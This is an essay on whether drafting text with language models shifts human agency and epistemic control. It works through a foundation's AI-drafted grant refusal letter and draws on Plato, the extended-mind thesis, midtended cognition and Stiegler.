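# Whether Using Language Models Hands Over Human Agency: Externalised Thought, Agency Smuggling and Entropy Smuggling

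## Language models, agency and the two charges of smuggling

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to write. People now use these programs to produce letters, reports, essays and computer code that they would once have had to think through themselves. Critics argue that this habit hands part of a person's agency (the capacity to act for one's own ends) to the model and weakens the person's ability to gain new knowledge. People also disagree about whether the resulting text carries the agency of the model's designers, the user who requested it, the people who wrote the training text, the model itself, or nobody.

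A small case illustrates most of the difficulty. The manager of a charitable foundation has to refuse a youth theatre's application for £20,000. She asks a model for a polite refusal letter, telling it only that the foundation can't fund the project this year. The model writes a letter that thanks the theatre, says the foundation cannot help "because its budget does not yet show how the work would continue", and invites a new application in the spring. She skims the letter, signs it and sends it. She decided to refuse the grant, but she never looked at the theatre's budget, and the foundation has no spring round. Who decided that the letter should include that reason and that invitation?

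Courts have begun to face questions of this kind. In a ruling that Techdirt covered in July 2026, the Regional Court of Munich treated the AI-written summaries above Google's search results as Google's own content and barred the company from spreading false claims about two publishers through them. A month later, Techdirt reported a decision by the Ninth Circuit, an American federal appeals court, on the federal hacking law. The court held that a person does the "accessing" of a computer even when an AI agent carries it out, but it is harder to determine which person.

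### How the letter comes about

The work starts long before the manager types anything. Developers begin with an artificial neural network, as Millière and Buckner explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026): layers of simple computing units with a numerical weight on each connection. They run text and code from websites, books and articles through it, often trillions of words. The network handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the ones before:

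P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

A training procedure then adjusts the weights to reduce the network's prediction errors. The resulting base model continues almost any text plausibly, but it does not reliably follow instructions and might well respond to the manager's request by adding more requests. But it has learned the conventions of the refusal letters in its training text, such as giving thanks, expressing regret and offering a reason.

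Post-training turns the base model into something a manager can use. Developers train it further on chosen examples of prompts (the texts users supply to direct the output) paired with suitable responses. Then they train it on responses that people have ranked, so that it favours answers those people found helpful, honest and harmless. If the rankers tended to prefer a refusal with an explanation to a curt one, the model's letters will show that preference, even though the rankers never see them.

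The manager's prompt comes in only at this point. The model computes a probability for each possible first token of the reply, a sampling procedure picks one at random according to those probabilities, and the program adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token. A letter of two hundred words takes well over two hundred rounds.

Suppose the grant letter so far ends "we are unable to fund the project because", and that only three words can follow, with invented and much simplified probabilities. "Our" has probability 0.5 and leads to a sentence about the foundation's limited funds. "Other" has 0.3 and leads to the strength of competing applications. "Its" has 0.2 and leads to some fault in the theatre's proposal. With plain sampling, one letter in five will then give a fault in the proposal as the reason. Once "its" is on the page, every later probability depends on it, so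 the rest of the letter will tend to support a criticism that came from a random draw.

Developers can change these odds without changing the model. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, lists the usual methods. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "our". A temperature setting T sharpens or flattens the distribution by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one. At T = 0.5 the three probabilities become roughly 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, so "its", which blames the theatre, appears about half as often. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose combined probability passes a threshold; with a threshold of 0.75, "our" and "other" remain and "its" can never appear. Whether a youth theatre is told that its budget was weak may therefore depend on a setting that the manager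 has never heard of.

The most advanced models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. They produce those steps by the same repeated prediction, but writing them out lets the models solve a wider class of problems.

Millière and Buckner describe the claim that a language model only predicts words as a "redescription fallacy". Post-training optimises a model for more than prediction, and the objective that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. The opposite temptation, to see intention behind fluent text, is at least as common. Askitas (2025), in *Notes on a World with Generative AI*, observes it even in experienced engineers. The effect has been familiar since the 1960s, when users responded emotionally to ELIZA, a simple chatbot that turned their own words back on them. The mechanics alone do not settle whether the model decided anything, because that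 also depends on what deciding requires.

### Three grades of agency

*Goal-directed control* is the least demanding kind of agency. A system has it when it directs its behaviour at a goal and adjusts as circumstances change. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, divide it into seven capacities, each a matter of degree: representing the surroundings and the available options, having goals, attaching expected values to the options, selecting among them, planning, learning from differences between expected and actual outcomes, and doing all this without outside control. Their simplest examples are a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and switches itself on when dust builds up, and a sponge larva, which can't plan but swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. A grain of sand in the current might follow the same path as the larva, but it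 would not be an agent, because nothing in it organises its movement around a goal. The goal can come from outside the system, and people mostly set the goals of present AI systems.

*Action for reasons* requires the agent to see something as counting in favour of what it does. This is closer to the usual scholarly definition, which *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) gives as "the capacity to act intentionally", though that essay stretches "intention" to cover any impetus for action so that machines can qualify. Keshet's definition is stricter and requires an agent's thoughts to mean something to the agent itself, whereas a thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature only for the people who read it. Keshet also requires that the agent be able to take its acts as its own. Someone who makes a promise understands that it binds them, can tell when they have broken it, and can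 answer for that. Someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure has not acted in this sense.

Enactive theorists, who start their account of mind from living things, use *self-maintaining autonomy* as their standard. *Transforming Agency* (2024) divides it into three conditions. The system must produce and sustain itself through its own activity (individuality), its own norms must determine what counts as going well or badly for it (normativity), and it must be the source of its interactions with the world (interactional asymmetry). On this analysis, language models do not meet the standard. "Autonomy" here means something much stronger than in engineering, where it means how far a machine can run without a user.

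These standards don't quite form the ladder that "grade" suggests. The sponge larva keeps itself alive, so it has a fair claim to enactive autonomy, but it acts for no reasons that it could own. The vacuum cleaner has only goal-directed control. Some writers would accept a weaker standard than any of the three. *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) grants that generative systems have no agency if agency requires conscious goals and deliberation. But it also credits them with a "structural agency" of their own, drawing on the sociologist Bruno Latour, who treated agency as distributed across networks of people and things.

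If goal-directed control is enough, the model arguably selected the sentence about the theatre's budget. The manager set the goal, a polite refusal, and the program supplied the means. Millière and Buckner report the philosopher Patrick Butlin's proposal that a system is an agent if it can learn to select outputs for their value in reaching a goal over several steps. They think that many systems built on language models arguably qualify. Writing one letter from one request is a weak example. A program that searched the foundation's files, drafted the letter, checked it against policy and sent it would be a stronger one.

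If deciding means acting for a reason, nobody decided on that sentence. The manager had reasons to refuse and to do it quickly, but the budget played no part in her thinking. The developers may have had reasons to favour refusals that include an explanation, but they had never heard of the theatre. Keshet holds that the program does not recognise reasons as reasons, and that randomness "introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". The forum essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues that people who read a text want to engage with the thinking that produced it. The theatre's director would find no one who had thought about the budget. Even so, Keshet leaves responsibility with designers, deployers, users and institutions, and the manager signed the refusal, so she can be answerable for a judgement that no one made.

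The model is not an agent by the enactive standard, because nothing is at stake for it in how the theatre takes the news. The standard is less useful for judging the manager. She is plainly a living agent, but that doesn't settle whether she exercised her agency over this sentence or merely let it through. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the letter and still disagree about whether the model decided anything, because they hold it to different standards.

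### Epistemic agency

The manager may also have lost some epistemic agency, which is control over what one asks, what one counts as evidence and what one comes to believe. Mizoguchi, Aburatani and colleagues (2026) define it similarly in *Vibe Compiler* and contrast it with receiving knowledge passively. They write that a user who leaves a model to build an argument serves only as its "signatory".

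That describes the manager fairly well. If she had written the letter herself, she would have had to ask why the foundation chose other projects over this one, and the answer might have been uncomfortable, or useful next year. Because the model drafted it, she didn't have to ask. If the theatre calls in a month, she may reread the letter and explain that there were concerns about the budget. By then she may believe this was the foundation's reason, though she got it from a sentence with no reasoning behind it.

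Delegating one letter matters little. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), which proposes a governance framework for humanlike AI systems, argues that the danger comes from many such delegations: "Each act of delegation is small; the aggregate is a transfer of agency." The framework treats this as a question of whether a decision is the user's own, and a decision can fail that test even when every belief involved is true. It also holds that surface consent is not evidence of autonomy. The manager's signature is surface consent. But whether small delegations add up to a transfer of agency is an empirical question, which a definition cannot settle.

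### The two charges

*Agency smuggling* is the charge that human choices enter a model's output unacknowledged, and that people then credit the result to the wrong agent. For example, the developers' preference for refusing gently and explaining why may have shaped the grant letter, while the theatre assumes that this is how the manager treats people.

*Entropy smuggling* is the charge that a text contains content the user never specified, which came from chance or the model's defaults but passes for someone's choice. For example, a random draw produced the criticism of the budget, but the theatre will read it as the foundation's verdict. The name comes from Claude Shannon's entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain an outcome is.

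Both phrases are informal labels without a settled source, but there is a literature on the problems they describe, and part of it suggests that the two charges are the same. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) argues that when a system such as ChatGPT gives varying answers, the variation comes from random parameters that developers deliberately built in, and so from human decisions. This is right about the odds, since someone set the temperature and a different setting would have changed the odds for the theatre. It is less convincing about the outcome, because a person who fixes the odds of a draw does not choose the result. No one at the company chose "its" for this letter, so the entropy charge still covers something that the agency charge does not.

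Tracing everything back to people also carries a risk. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) accepts that talk of machine agency can mask the human agency and labour behind a system, but warns that anyone who rules out machine agency from the start will never notice "when we are giving up our agency" to machines. People worried about agency smuggling and people worried about handing agency over therefore have reason to distrust each other's vocabulary.

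The closest published concept to agency smuggling is agency laundering, which Rubel, Castro and Pham define in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019). In one of their examples, a university department chair wants to abolish a field of study without facing its defenders. She gives the decision to a committee whose members she knows are hostile to the field, and when people complain, she replies that the committee decided. On their definition, a person launders her agency when she is morally responsible for some domain, gives another person, process or thing a causal role in it, and attributes some reassuring quality to its actions, such as neutrality or reliability. She must also thereby obscure the extent of her own causal role and, as a result, fail to account properly for what happens.

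The manager does not meet that definition, because she has ascribed no special quality to the model and the theatre doesn't know that she used one. She would meet it if she answered the theatre's complaint by saying that an impartial system had assessed the budget. Laundering moves responsibility from a person to a process, whereas in the grant letter credit moves from a process to a person, without anyone having intended to hide anything.

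## Putting thought into notebooks, tools and generated text

The grant letter makes the manager look as if she had judged a budget that she never opened. Plato worried about something similar in the *Phaedrus*, written in the fourth century BC. Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth presents King Thamus with the art of writing and promises that it will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. Thamus answers that the inventor of an art is not the one to judge its effects on users. He says that people who trust written marks will stop exercising their own memory, so Theuth has found an aid to "reminding" and not to memory. He adds that they will read many things without instruction and seem to know what they don't.

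Socrates himself adds that written words look intelligent, but anyone who questions them gets the same words again. He also says that a text under unfair attack needs its "father", the author, to defend it.

The complaints about disuse and about seeming to know both apply easily to language models, and disuse could now weaken more than memory. Just before the story, Socrates mocks the rhetorician Tisias, who taught that a speaker in court should say what sounds probable and ignore what happened. The sentence about the budget is an example of what Tisias recommended. It sounds probable because weak budgets are a common reason for refusing grants, whether or not this one was weak. The complaint about silence fits less well, since a chatbot will keep answering questions about its text. But it can't take the father's place. If the theatre's director rings to ask what was wrong with the budget,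 the manager won't know, and the model, which never saw the budget, could only produce more text.

Plato warned about writing but did not want to abolish it. Socrates lets people write down reminders for their old age, and *Plato's Prescription* (Sutherland, 2023) reads the dialogue as advice on how to use writing well. Templeton Ideas' *Plato Warned Us About ChatGPT* points out that the warning survives only because Plato wrote it down. Socrates requires readers to know the matter already, so that the text can remind them of it. A notebook can easily meet that requirement, but a letter that somebody else composed may not.

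### Storing, transforming and generating

External aids differ in how much of the result comes from the user. An aid *stores* a thought when it gives back what the user put in. It *transforms* a thought when it applies a rule the user knows, so that the input and the rule together determine the output. It *generates* when the output contains something not determined by the input or by any rule the user knows. A rough test is to give two competent aids of the same kind the same input and see whether the results match.

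A diary stores what someone writes in it. People often work out what they think while writing in one, but anything new on the page came from them. A calculator transforms its input, and any working one gives 391 for 17 × 23. Someone who can't do the multiplication in their head still knows which operation they asked for and could check the answer on paper.

A typist who takes down every word of a dictated letter is doing something close to storage. Most secretaries also tidy the grammar and drop the false starts. If a manager at a foundation says only "tell them no, and be nice about it", the secretary becomes a ghostwriter. A ghostwriter generates text, since two ghostwriters given that instruction would write different letters. A good one would also ask why the foundation was refusing, which is how a client's own reasons get into a text that the client didn't write.

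A language model can do all of these jobs. Someone who pastes in the minutes of a meeting and asks for the date of the next one is using it as a store, and someone who asks it to correct their spelling is using it almost as a transformer. The manager used it as a ghostwriter who didn't check back with them. The categories therefore describe uses rather than devices, and the boundaries between them aren't sharp. A translation leaves less open than a refusal letter does, but two translators still disagree. Switching off the randomness doesn't turn generating into transforming. With greedy decoding, the same prompt should yield the same letter each time, but the rule consists of a vast number of weights, and the manager could not have used it to predict or check the sentence about the budget.

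A person can also know which rule an aid applies without understanding the rule. The French philosopher Bernard Stiegler (2016), in *Making a Mouk*, distinguishes knowing something from using a procedure "without knowing whether it is rational or correct". A pupil who has learned only which keys produce a percentage is using a procedure in this way. A calculator can leave its user ignorant too, though the ignorance is easier to notice and repair.

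### Otto's notebook

Thamus assumes that writing is not part of the person who uses it. In *The extended mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers reject this assumption. They start from the video game Tetris, in which players rotate falling shapes to fit gaps below. Rotating a shape mentally takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while choosing and pressing the rotation button takes about 300. Players press the button partly to find out whether the shape will fit, so the rotation on the screen does work that the brain would otherwise do. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a neural implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer. If the implant's work counts as thinking, they see no good reason to exclude the button, which differs mainly in being outside the skull.

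According to the parity principle, a part of the world is part of a cognitive process when it does something that we would readily call part of that process if it were done in the head.

To extend their argument from cognitive processes to beliefs, Clark and Chalmers compare two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes new information in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in the notebook and walks there too.

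1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, because the information was in her memory, ready to guide her.
2. The entry in Otto's notebook was ready to guide him in the same way.
3. What makes a piece of information a belief is the role it plays, wherever it happens to be.
4. So Otto also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up.

The obvious objections are that Otto might lose the notebook and that he has to read it, whereas Inga just remembers. Clark and Chalmers reply to the first that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain, and to the second that treating Otto's reading as perception of something external assumes the boundary in dispute. The argument depends most on its third premise. Some critics reject that premise because they think ink has only the meaning people give it, whereas brain states have meaning of their own.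 Keshet makes the same point with the thermometer example.

The thesis needs limits, or it would imply that people know everything in the reference works they own. Clark joked elsewhere that nobody knows all the facts in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* just by paying the instalments and finding room for it in the garage (quoted in Smart 2017, *Extended Cognition and the Internet*). Clark and Chalmers name four features that make Otto's case so clear: the notebook is constantly there and he rarely acts without consulting it; he can easily get at the information; he automatically endorses what he finds; and the information is there because he consciously endorsed it in the past. They call the requirement of past endorsement "arguable", because people might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering.

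### A chatbot in the notebook's place

Suppose the manager has drafted every letter for two years with a chatbot on her phone. She may always have the phone with her, but the condition of constant availability requires access to the information, not just the device. When Smart applied the conditions to the Web and to phones, before today's chatbots existed, he noticed that Otto's notebook carries its contents with it, while a phone without a signal may carry nothing useful. A chatbot that runs on a company's servers has the same weakness and another, because the sentence about the budget did not exist anywhere until the program produced it. Otto's address was on the page before he looked, which is why it makes sense to say that he already believed it.

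A defender could reply that human memory also rebuilds much of what it recalls, and that a chatbot that always gives the right address is as good as a notebook. This seems fair for stable facts, but it doesn't cover a reason for refusal that appears in one letter out of five.

The chatbot meets the condition of easy access at least as well as the notebook, although its answer may change with the wording of the question.

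The manager meets the automatic endorsement condition by skimming and signing, while a colleague who checks every line does not. Oddly, this gives the careless user the better claim that the chatbot is part of her mind. Philosophy of Brains' *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* challenges the condition with the case of Dotto, a healthy man who never trusts the names that come to mind when he sees a face, although they are always correct. It is hard to deny that Dotto remembers the names. If he does, people can doubt what comes to mind and still be remembering it, so the colleague's checking should not count against her either.

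The sentence about the budget does not meet the condition of past endorsement, because the manager had never accepted that the budget was weak before she read the draft letter. Dropping the condition, as Clark and Chalmers tentatively suggest, makes it hard to explain why she didn't already believe it before reading the draft. They ask a similar question, whether a reader believes the contents of a page before reading it, and leave it unanswered.

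The conditions therefore suit a chatbot that stores a person's thoughts, but not one that generates text. If the manager had typed her own reasons into it in March and retrieved them in May, she would be much like Otto. But these are conditions for having a *belief*, and a generated sentence might still be part of a *process* of thinking. Clark and Chalmers count rearranging Scrabble tiles as part of thought, and they mention a philosopher who thinks best by writing. By the parity principle, if the remark about the budget had simply occurred to the manager, it would have been part of her thinking. But she would then have connected it with other things she knew, including that she had never looked at the budget. The letter went out because she didn't make that connection. If she had read the draft properly, the case for calling it part of her thinking would be much stronger.

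If a chatbot becomes part of someone's mind, the company that runs it gains unusual power over that person. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with a person's environment may sometimes matter morally as much as interfering with the person. On that view, a developer who replaces a model overnight may be doing something closer to altering its users' minds than to updating a product.

Clark later asked whether a language model could itself be an extended system. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) built "Digital Andy" by connecting a GPT-3.5 model to a database of 58 of Clark's publications, nearly a million words cut into passages. When someone asks a question, the program finds the passages closest to it in meaning, either twenty paragraphs or five longer sections, and adds them to the prompt. Digital Andy's ability to answer as Clark would therefore depends partly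 on a store outside the model, much as Otto's ability to find the museum depends on his notebook. Smart, Clowes and Clark nevertheless conclude that Digital Andy is not an extended system. So even a founder of the theory doesn't think that relying on an outside store is enough. This is a reason to be cautious about treating people who rely on chatbots as extended systems, though the paper's conclusion concerns a machine.

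Digital Andy's program can list the passages it retrieved, which lets a reader compare Clark's own words with what the model made of them. The manager could have used such a list, but her letter came without one, and she had no notes for it to include.

### Suggestions that arrive before the intention

The extended mind is one of a family of views called 4E cognition, which hold that thinking is embodied, embedded in surroundings, enacted through activity and sometimes extended into tools. Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, applies 4E cognition to language models and calls them "linguistic enactors" because they take part in human sense-making through language rather than a body. He goes further than Clark and Chalmers and argues that models help to constitute the purposes and norms with which people act, rather than only influencing people from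 outside. A small example would be foundations coming to feel that every rejection letter must end with an invitation to reapply because the models' drafts always do.

Another line of research, distributed cognition, studies the whole group. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) explains that it examines how people, objects and established practices share cognitive work, whereas extended-mind theory concerns one person's mind. This shifts attention to the rest of the foundation, where the minutes of the grants meeting may well record the real reason for the refusal. In that case the foundation knew why it had said no, and the fault lay in a drafting process that didn't use the minutes.

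Noller also reports several critics of the 4E tradition. Aagaard criticises a "dogma of harmony", the assumption that people and their tools cooperate, which overlooks distraction and loss of skill. Slaby describes "mind invasion", in which surrounding institutions and technologies shape how people feel and act, often against their earlier inclinations. Haraldsen objects that older aids such as writing and the art of memory served their users' goals, whereas many digital systems serve companies whose interests differ from their users'. This is the most damaging objection to the comparison with a notebook. None of Otto's four conditions concerns whose interests the notebook serves, because that is rarely in question with a paper notebook.

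Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative Midtended Cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, think that extended-mind theory has a more basic gap. They begin with a speaker who finds the philosopher Gilles Deleuze inspiring but can't think of the word to criticise his writing. A colleague suggests "abstruse". The speaker adopts the word as their own, to express an opinion they already held, and carries on. Software can now suggest words in the same way while a person types.

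They call this "midtended" cognition, halfway between intended and extended, and take the term from *Transforming Agency*, which Barandiaran co-wrote. It occurs when a generative system's contributions become a constitutive part of how a person intentionally makes something, and the person keeps some sense of agency or authorship over the result. The person has to adopt what the system offers as part of their own creative activity, not just work alongside it.

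The concept has two dimensions. *Width* is how much context the system is sensitive to. For someone writing an academic paper, this ranges from the last word typed, through the last sentence, the whole draft and the writer's chosen sources and notes, to everything the writer has ever written or read. *Depth* is how finely the contributions of person and system interlock. At the shallow end, they exchange whole products or large pieces, such as paragraphs. At greater depth, they alternate word by word, then by single letters and movements that the writer hardly notices. At the deepest end, the system would be connected to the body or the brain. Midtension occupies the middle of this range. Ordinary chatbot exchanges, in which the user enters a prompt and receives a finished text, count as "conversation".

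The grant letter was therefore a case of conversation. It would have been midtended if the manager had typed "we are unable to fund the project because" into her email program, seen "its budget does not yet show" appear in grey, and pressed the key to accept it.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo argue that extended-mind theory can't properly describe writing with generated text because it grew up around memory, where the ideal aid is stable and passive. In its standard example, Otto decides what to believe and records it in his notebook. The person is the only source of new content, so the less someone notices a tool, the more fully it seems to be theirs. They give the counterexample of a smart tennis racket that anticipates and corrects the player's swing, though the player may feel only a smooth stroke. They also imagine a potter whose clay has begun to shape itself, guided by the history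 of pottery and the potter's earlier work. Autocompletion similarly affects writers while they are still forming an intention.

They don't think theories of social interaction fill the gap, because a language model is not an autonomous partner. Its text is "purpose-structured", meaning that it is shaped by the purposes of the people who wrote the training data and by later training, but is not itself purposeful.

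Clark and Chalmers can partly answer this criticism, because they already allowed that a secretary or a collaborator might hold some of one's beliefs, and that a group brainstorming around a table might think together. None of these is passive. So the criticism counts more against Otto's four conditions than against the general idea that thinking can spread beyond the head. It also shows that Otto's notebook, the favourite example, was an unusually easy case.

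The concept of midtension has its own weak point, the "sense of authorship". Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo say that people may adopt a suggestion because it is what they were about to write, or would have written with more time or reading. They may also do so out of trust, laziness or fear that their own standards are lower than the system's. The speaker who took up "abstruse" had an opinion but lacked a word for it. The manager who presses the key has no opinion about the budget, and the suggestion gives her one. Both may feel like authors, so the definition groups the two cases together, although only the speaker supplied the opinion expressed.

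Asking what a person would have chosen anyway doesn't reliably separate them. In another of the paper's examples, a diner hesitates over the wine and a voice in his smart glasses suggests a white that suits the fish and his known tastes. The winemaker has paid for the recommendation. The diner might well have picked that wine himself, but he might equally have picked either of two others. The authors accept that a feeling of authorship doesn't make the result authentically the user's. They add that a system tuned to someone's whole life might also be invisibly tuned to the interests of the company behind it.

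### Many drafts at once

In *AI As A Writing Tool*, the philosopher Neil Levy argues for putting thoughts outside the head as fast as possible. Writing has always helped people think, he argues, because they can rearrange their thoughts on paper until they see new connections. He cites the physicist Richard Feynman, who insisted that his notes were the work itself and not a record of it. A language model speeds this up by producing several versions of a written thought almost instantly, and by comparing them the writer may notice something they missed in the first.

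The grant letter gives a way to test this. Suppose the manager asks for ten drafts instead of one. With the simplified odds used earlier (0.5 for limited funds, 0.3 for stronger competitors and 0.2 for a fault in the proposal), there is about an 86% chance that all three reasons appear among the ten. She would then probably see incompatible explanations and realise that somebody has to decide which is true, a choice that the single draft hid. This only helps if she compares the drafts, though, and the model doesn't save her any time on that.

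Levy is just as concerned about what writers miss by working faster. While reviewing and rephrasing familiar literature, which he had expected to be drudgery, he has noticed relations between ideas, or a lack of clarity, that changed his hypothesis. This work also taught him the field well enough to form hypotheses. He suspects that people who learned to write before language models lose less by handing it over than people who are still learning.

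Levy's own small trial went rather well. An AI editing tool found one or two typos in the post, and although he rejected almost all of its suggestions on style, several made him rephrase the passage in his own way. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo describe a more deliberate form of this, in which a writer looks at what the system proposes in order to write something different. In both cases the writer has a view of what the text should be and can judge the suggestions against it. Levy expects the benefits of these tools to outweigh their drawbacks. His reasons are most convincing for writers like himself, who start with a thought of their own and are practised at spotting bad versions of it.

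### Stiegler on knowledge that does not come back

Stiegler is much less hopeful about what machines do to knowledge. He agrees that people need outside aids. In *For a Neganthropology of Automatic Society*, he holds that knowledge can be formed only by being put outside the head, and *Anamnesis and Hypomnesis*, from Ars Industrialis, the association he belonged to, describes writing a manuscript as a way for thought to reflect on itself. He sees a problem when nobody takes the knowledge back in. He calls this "proletarianisation", the condition of people whose knowledge has moved into a system that works without their ever having to relearn it.

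Stiegler distinguishes three forms of retention. A listener holds on to the opening notes of a melody while hearing the rest, later remembers the melody, and may also write it down or record it. Stiegler calls the written or recorded trace a "tertiary retention", and thinks each new kind of trace has made people lose a kind of knowledge. In his account, machines took over workers' skills in the nineteenth century, television replaced much of people's knowledge of how to live in the twentieth, and digital systems are displacing theoretical knowledge in the twenty-first. He regards Socrates' complaint about writing as an early warning of this process.

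His theory allows for benefit as well as decline. He calls every technique a *pharmakon*, a Greek word that can mean either a remedy or a poison. Plato used the word for writing, and the English version on Perseus translates it as "elixir". Ars Industrialis' *Vocabulary* traces the theory's use of the word to the philosopher Jacques Derrida, who argued that thinking for oneself and depending on something outside oneself are always mixed, even where Plato treats them as opposites.

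Stiegler describes the same two-sidedness in terms of entropy. By "entropy" he means, roughly, a drift towards uniformity and closure, in which living species, cultures and ways of thinking lose their differences. "Negentropy" is the opposite tendency, the production of new differences and possibilities, and every tool has effects of both kinds. He admits that negentropy is difficult to measure because it depends on the observer and on the place observed. Shannon's entropy is a different concept, which measures uncertainty in bits, and the two can move in opposite directions. If every foundation used greedy decoding and every refusal therefore blamed limited funds, Shannon's entropy for the stated reason would fall to zero, while entropy in Stiegler's sense would rise because the letters had become all alike.

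According to Labourdette's *Notes for a philosophy at the age of artificial intelligences*, the philosopher Anne Alombert extends Stiegler's claim to language models in two 2025 books, arguing that these models proletarianise people's expression and wear down their cognitive capacities. Whether the claim applies depends on what the tool does.

It fits a factory machine best, because the machine embodies the worker's skill and the next generation never learns it. It fits writing poorly, because a reader can take in again what was written down, as Otto does every day. A calculator falls in between. Many of its users never learn long multiplication, but the rule remains public, and any of them could learn it in a few afternoons.

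In the factory, the workers whose skill went into the machines were also the ones who lost it. A language model's skill came from the countless people who wrote its training text, and they didn't lose it by writing. The user, who contributed little or none of that text, risks losing skill because they now have less reason to practise. Getting the skill back is also harder than with a calculator, since nobody can learn to write a good refusal letter by studying the model's weights, although a user might learn something by reading the model's letters attentively. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) concludes that handing cognitive work to AI can impede learning a skill and let existing skill decay, with the risk depending on how people use it.

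Stiegler's term doesn't quite describe what happened to the reason for the refusal. Neither the manager nor anyone whose writing trained the model ever knew what was wrong with the theatre's budget, so no knowledge of it moved into the machine, but the manager did miss a chance to find out.

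## The argument that delegated thinking hands over agency

The foundation manager missed a chance to find out why her foundation had turned the theatre down. Some critics think that a loss of this kind comes with any writing that people delegate to a model. Their case, put into steps, runs as follows:

1. Finding the words for a thought is part of forming it.
2. When a model writes, it settles most of what finding the words would have settled.
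3. People have agency over a thought only so far as they make or control those choices.
4. So their agency over the thought shrinks.
5. They often cannot inspect, contest or take back what the model settled, so the agency is sequestered.

This reconstruction draws on several writers, none of whom defends all of it. O'Sullivan, in *Writing is thinking*, holds the first two premises outright. He comes close to the third when he says that the real measure of authorship is whether someone owns the written argument, since anyone can own a topic. The fourth step is a conclusion from the first three. The fifth draws on his remark that users can't know whether they would have arrived at the same text themselves, and on the warning in *The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) that AI systems increasingly act before a person has taken any initiative.

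The last two steps are different objections. People hand off agency when they let something else make choices they would otherwise have made, without keeping control of those choices. They sequester it when they also lose the ability to inspect, contest or take back the choices. An investor who lets a broker pick her shares has handed off agency, but she can quickly take it back if the broker sends her a monthly list of the shares and sells when she says so. If she puts the money into a fund that keeps its holdings secret and locks investors in for ten years, she has sequestered it.

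A eulogy is a good test because it mostly expresses what the speaker thinks of the dead person. Suppose Nora has to speak at the funeral of her father, Frank, who spent his evenings repairing old radios and once refused to speak to her for two years. In one version, she writes the eulogy alone over two evenings. In another, she gives a model a one-page outline covering the radios, the silence and the phone call that ended it, in the order she wants them told, and tells it to leave out his drinking. In the third, she types "Write a eulogy for my father Frank, 78, who loved repairing radios" and reads out the result.

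### Finding the words

O'Sullivan is answering people who defend AI-assisted writing by saying that the idea was theirs. He thinks they had only a "felt sense" before prompting, which is a term from research on how people compose for a hunch that something interesting lies nearby. Such a hunch fits thousands of statements, many of which contradict each other. People discover by writing which of these they can defend, or that they had conflated two ideas, or that they had no idea at all.

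The version Nora writes alone shows what he means. She writes "Dad was a patient man" and looks for an example. She remembers him bent over a radio for three hours, but also that he could never sit through a school concert. She realises that he was patient with things but impatient with people. She had not put it that way before, and it changes how she tells the story of the two years.

Dictation looks like a counterexample, since Milton dictated *Paradise Lost* and nobody doubts that he wrote it. O'Sullivan replies that people who dictate still form, hear and revise their own sentences. He adds that Henry James's style changed when he began to dictate, which suggests that how people compose changes what they think. That seems right, but it also shows why the argument needs its third premise, because nobody concludes that James lost agency over his thought when dictation changed it.

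O'Sullivan accepts that people write plenty of boilerplate without thinking. But he says the thinking is never complete before the writer finds the words, and this is too strong. An electrician who has traced a fault with a meter knows what is wrong before he writes his report.

In *Writing Is Not Thinking*, the economist Fourie (2026) replaces the slogan with seven tasks: putting settled content into grammatical form, making a vague idea explicit enough to examine, producing alternatives, revising, selecting and verifying, designing a narrative, and practising for next time. He thinks people can often delegate the first task, but that the second is different because people learn and discover things by making a vague idea explicit.

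Two researchers illustrate the difference. One is a historian whose archive contains a document that doesn't fit the familiar explanation. She asks a model for a draft before she has stated the problem herself, and gets a clear version of the familiar explanation. From then on she compares revisions with that finished text instead of building an account from the archive. The other researcher has good data but needs three hours to write a page of English that a native speaker could write in one hour. If she already knows what she wants to say, the model removes extra work that had nothing to do with the quality of her evidence.

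Fourie gives the two kinds of delegation separate symbols, each running from 0 to 1. The share of sentence-writing that goes to the model is d_L, and the share of the work of first putting the problem into words is d_R. He then models a writer's judgement, J, from one period to the next:

Jₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)Jₜ + L(g(d_R), r, v, f; Jₜ)

Judgement fades at the rate δ, and four activities rebuild it: the writer's own formulation of problems (g), revision (r), verification (v) and feedback from others (f). Formulation falls as d_R rises, but it need not fall as d_L rises. The historian who asks for an answer first has a high d_R and a high d_L. Someone who writes a rough account and then asks for help with the language has a high d_L but a d_R near zero. Fourie says that the four activities are a modelling choice, not an estimate.

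The economist Deirdre McCloskey had already rejected the assumption behind this kind of accounting, that content and expression can be separated. She argued that authors discover the details of an argument, and often a flaw in its foundations, only by writing it out. Fourie accepts that writing forms content, and admits he can't fully answer her doubt that producing a text and judging it are separate activities. He therefore limits part of his model to tasks in which the two interact weakly. They interact least in a settled description of a method and most in an original argument from unsettled evidence.

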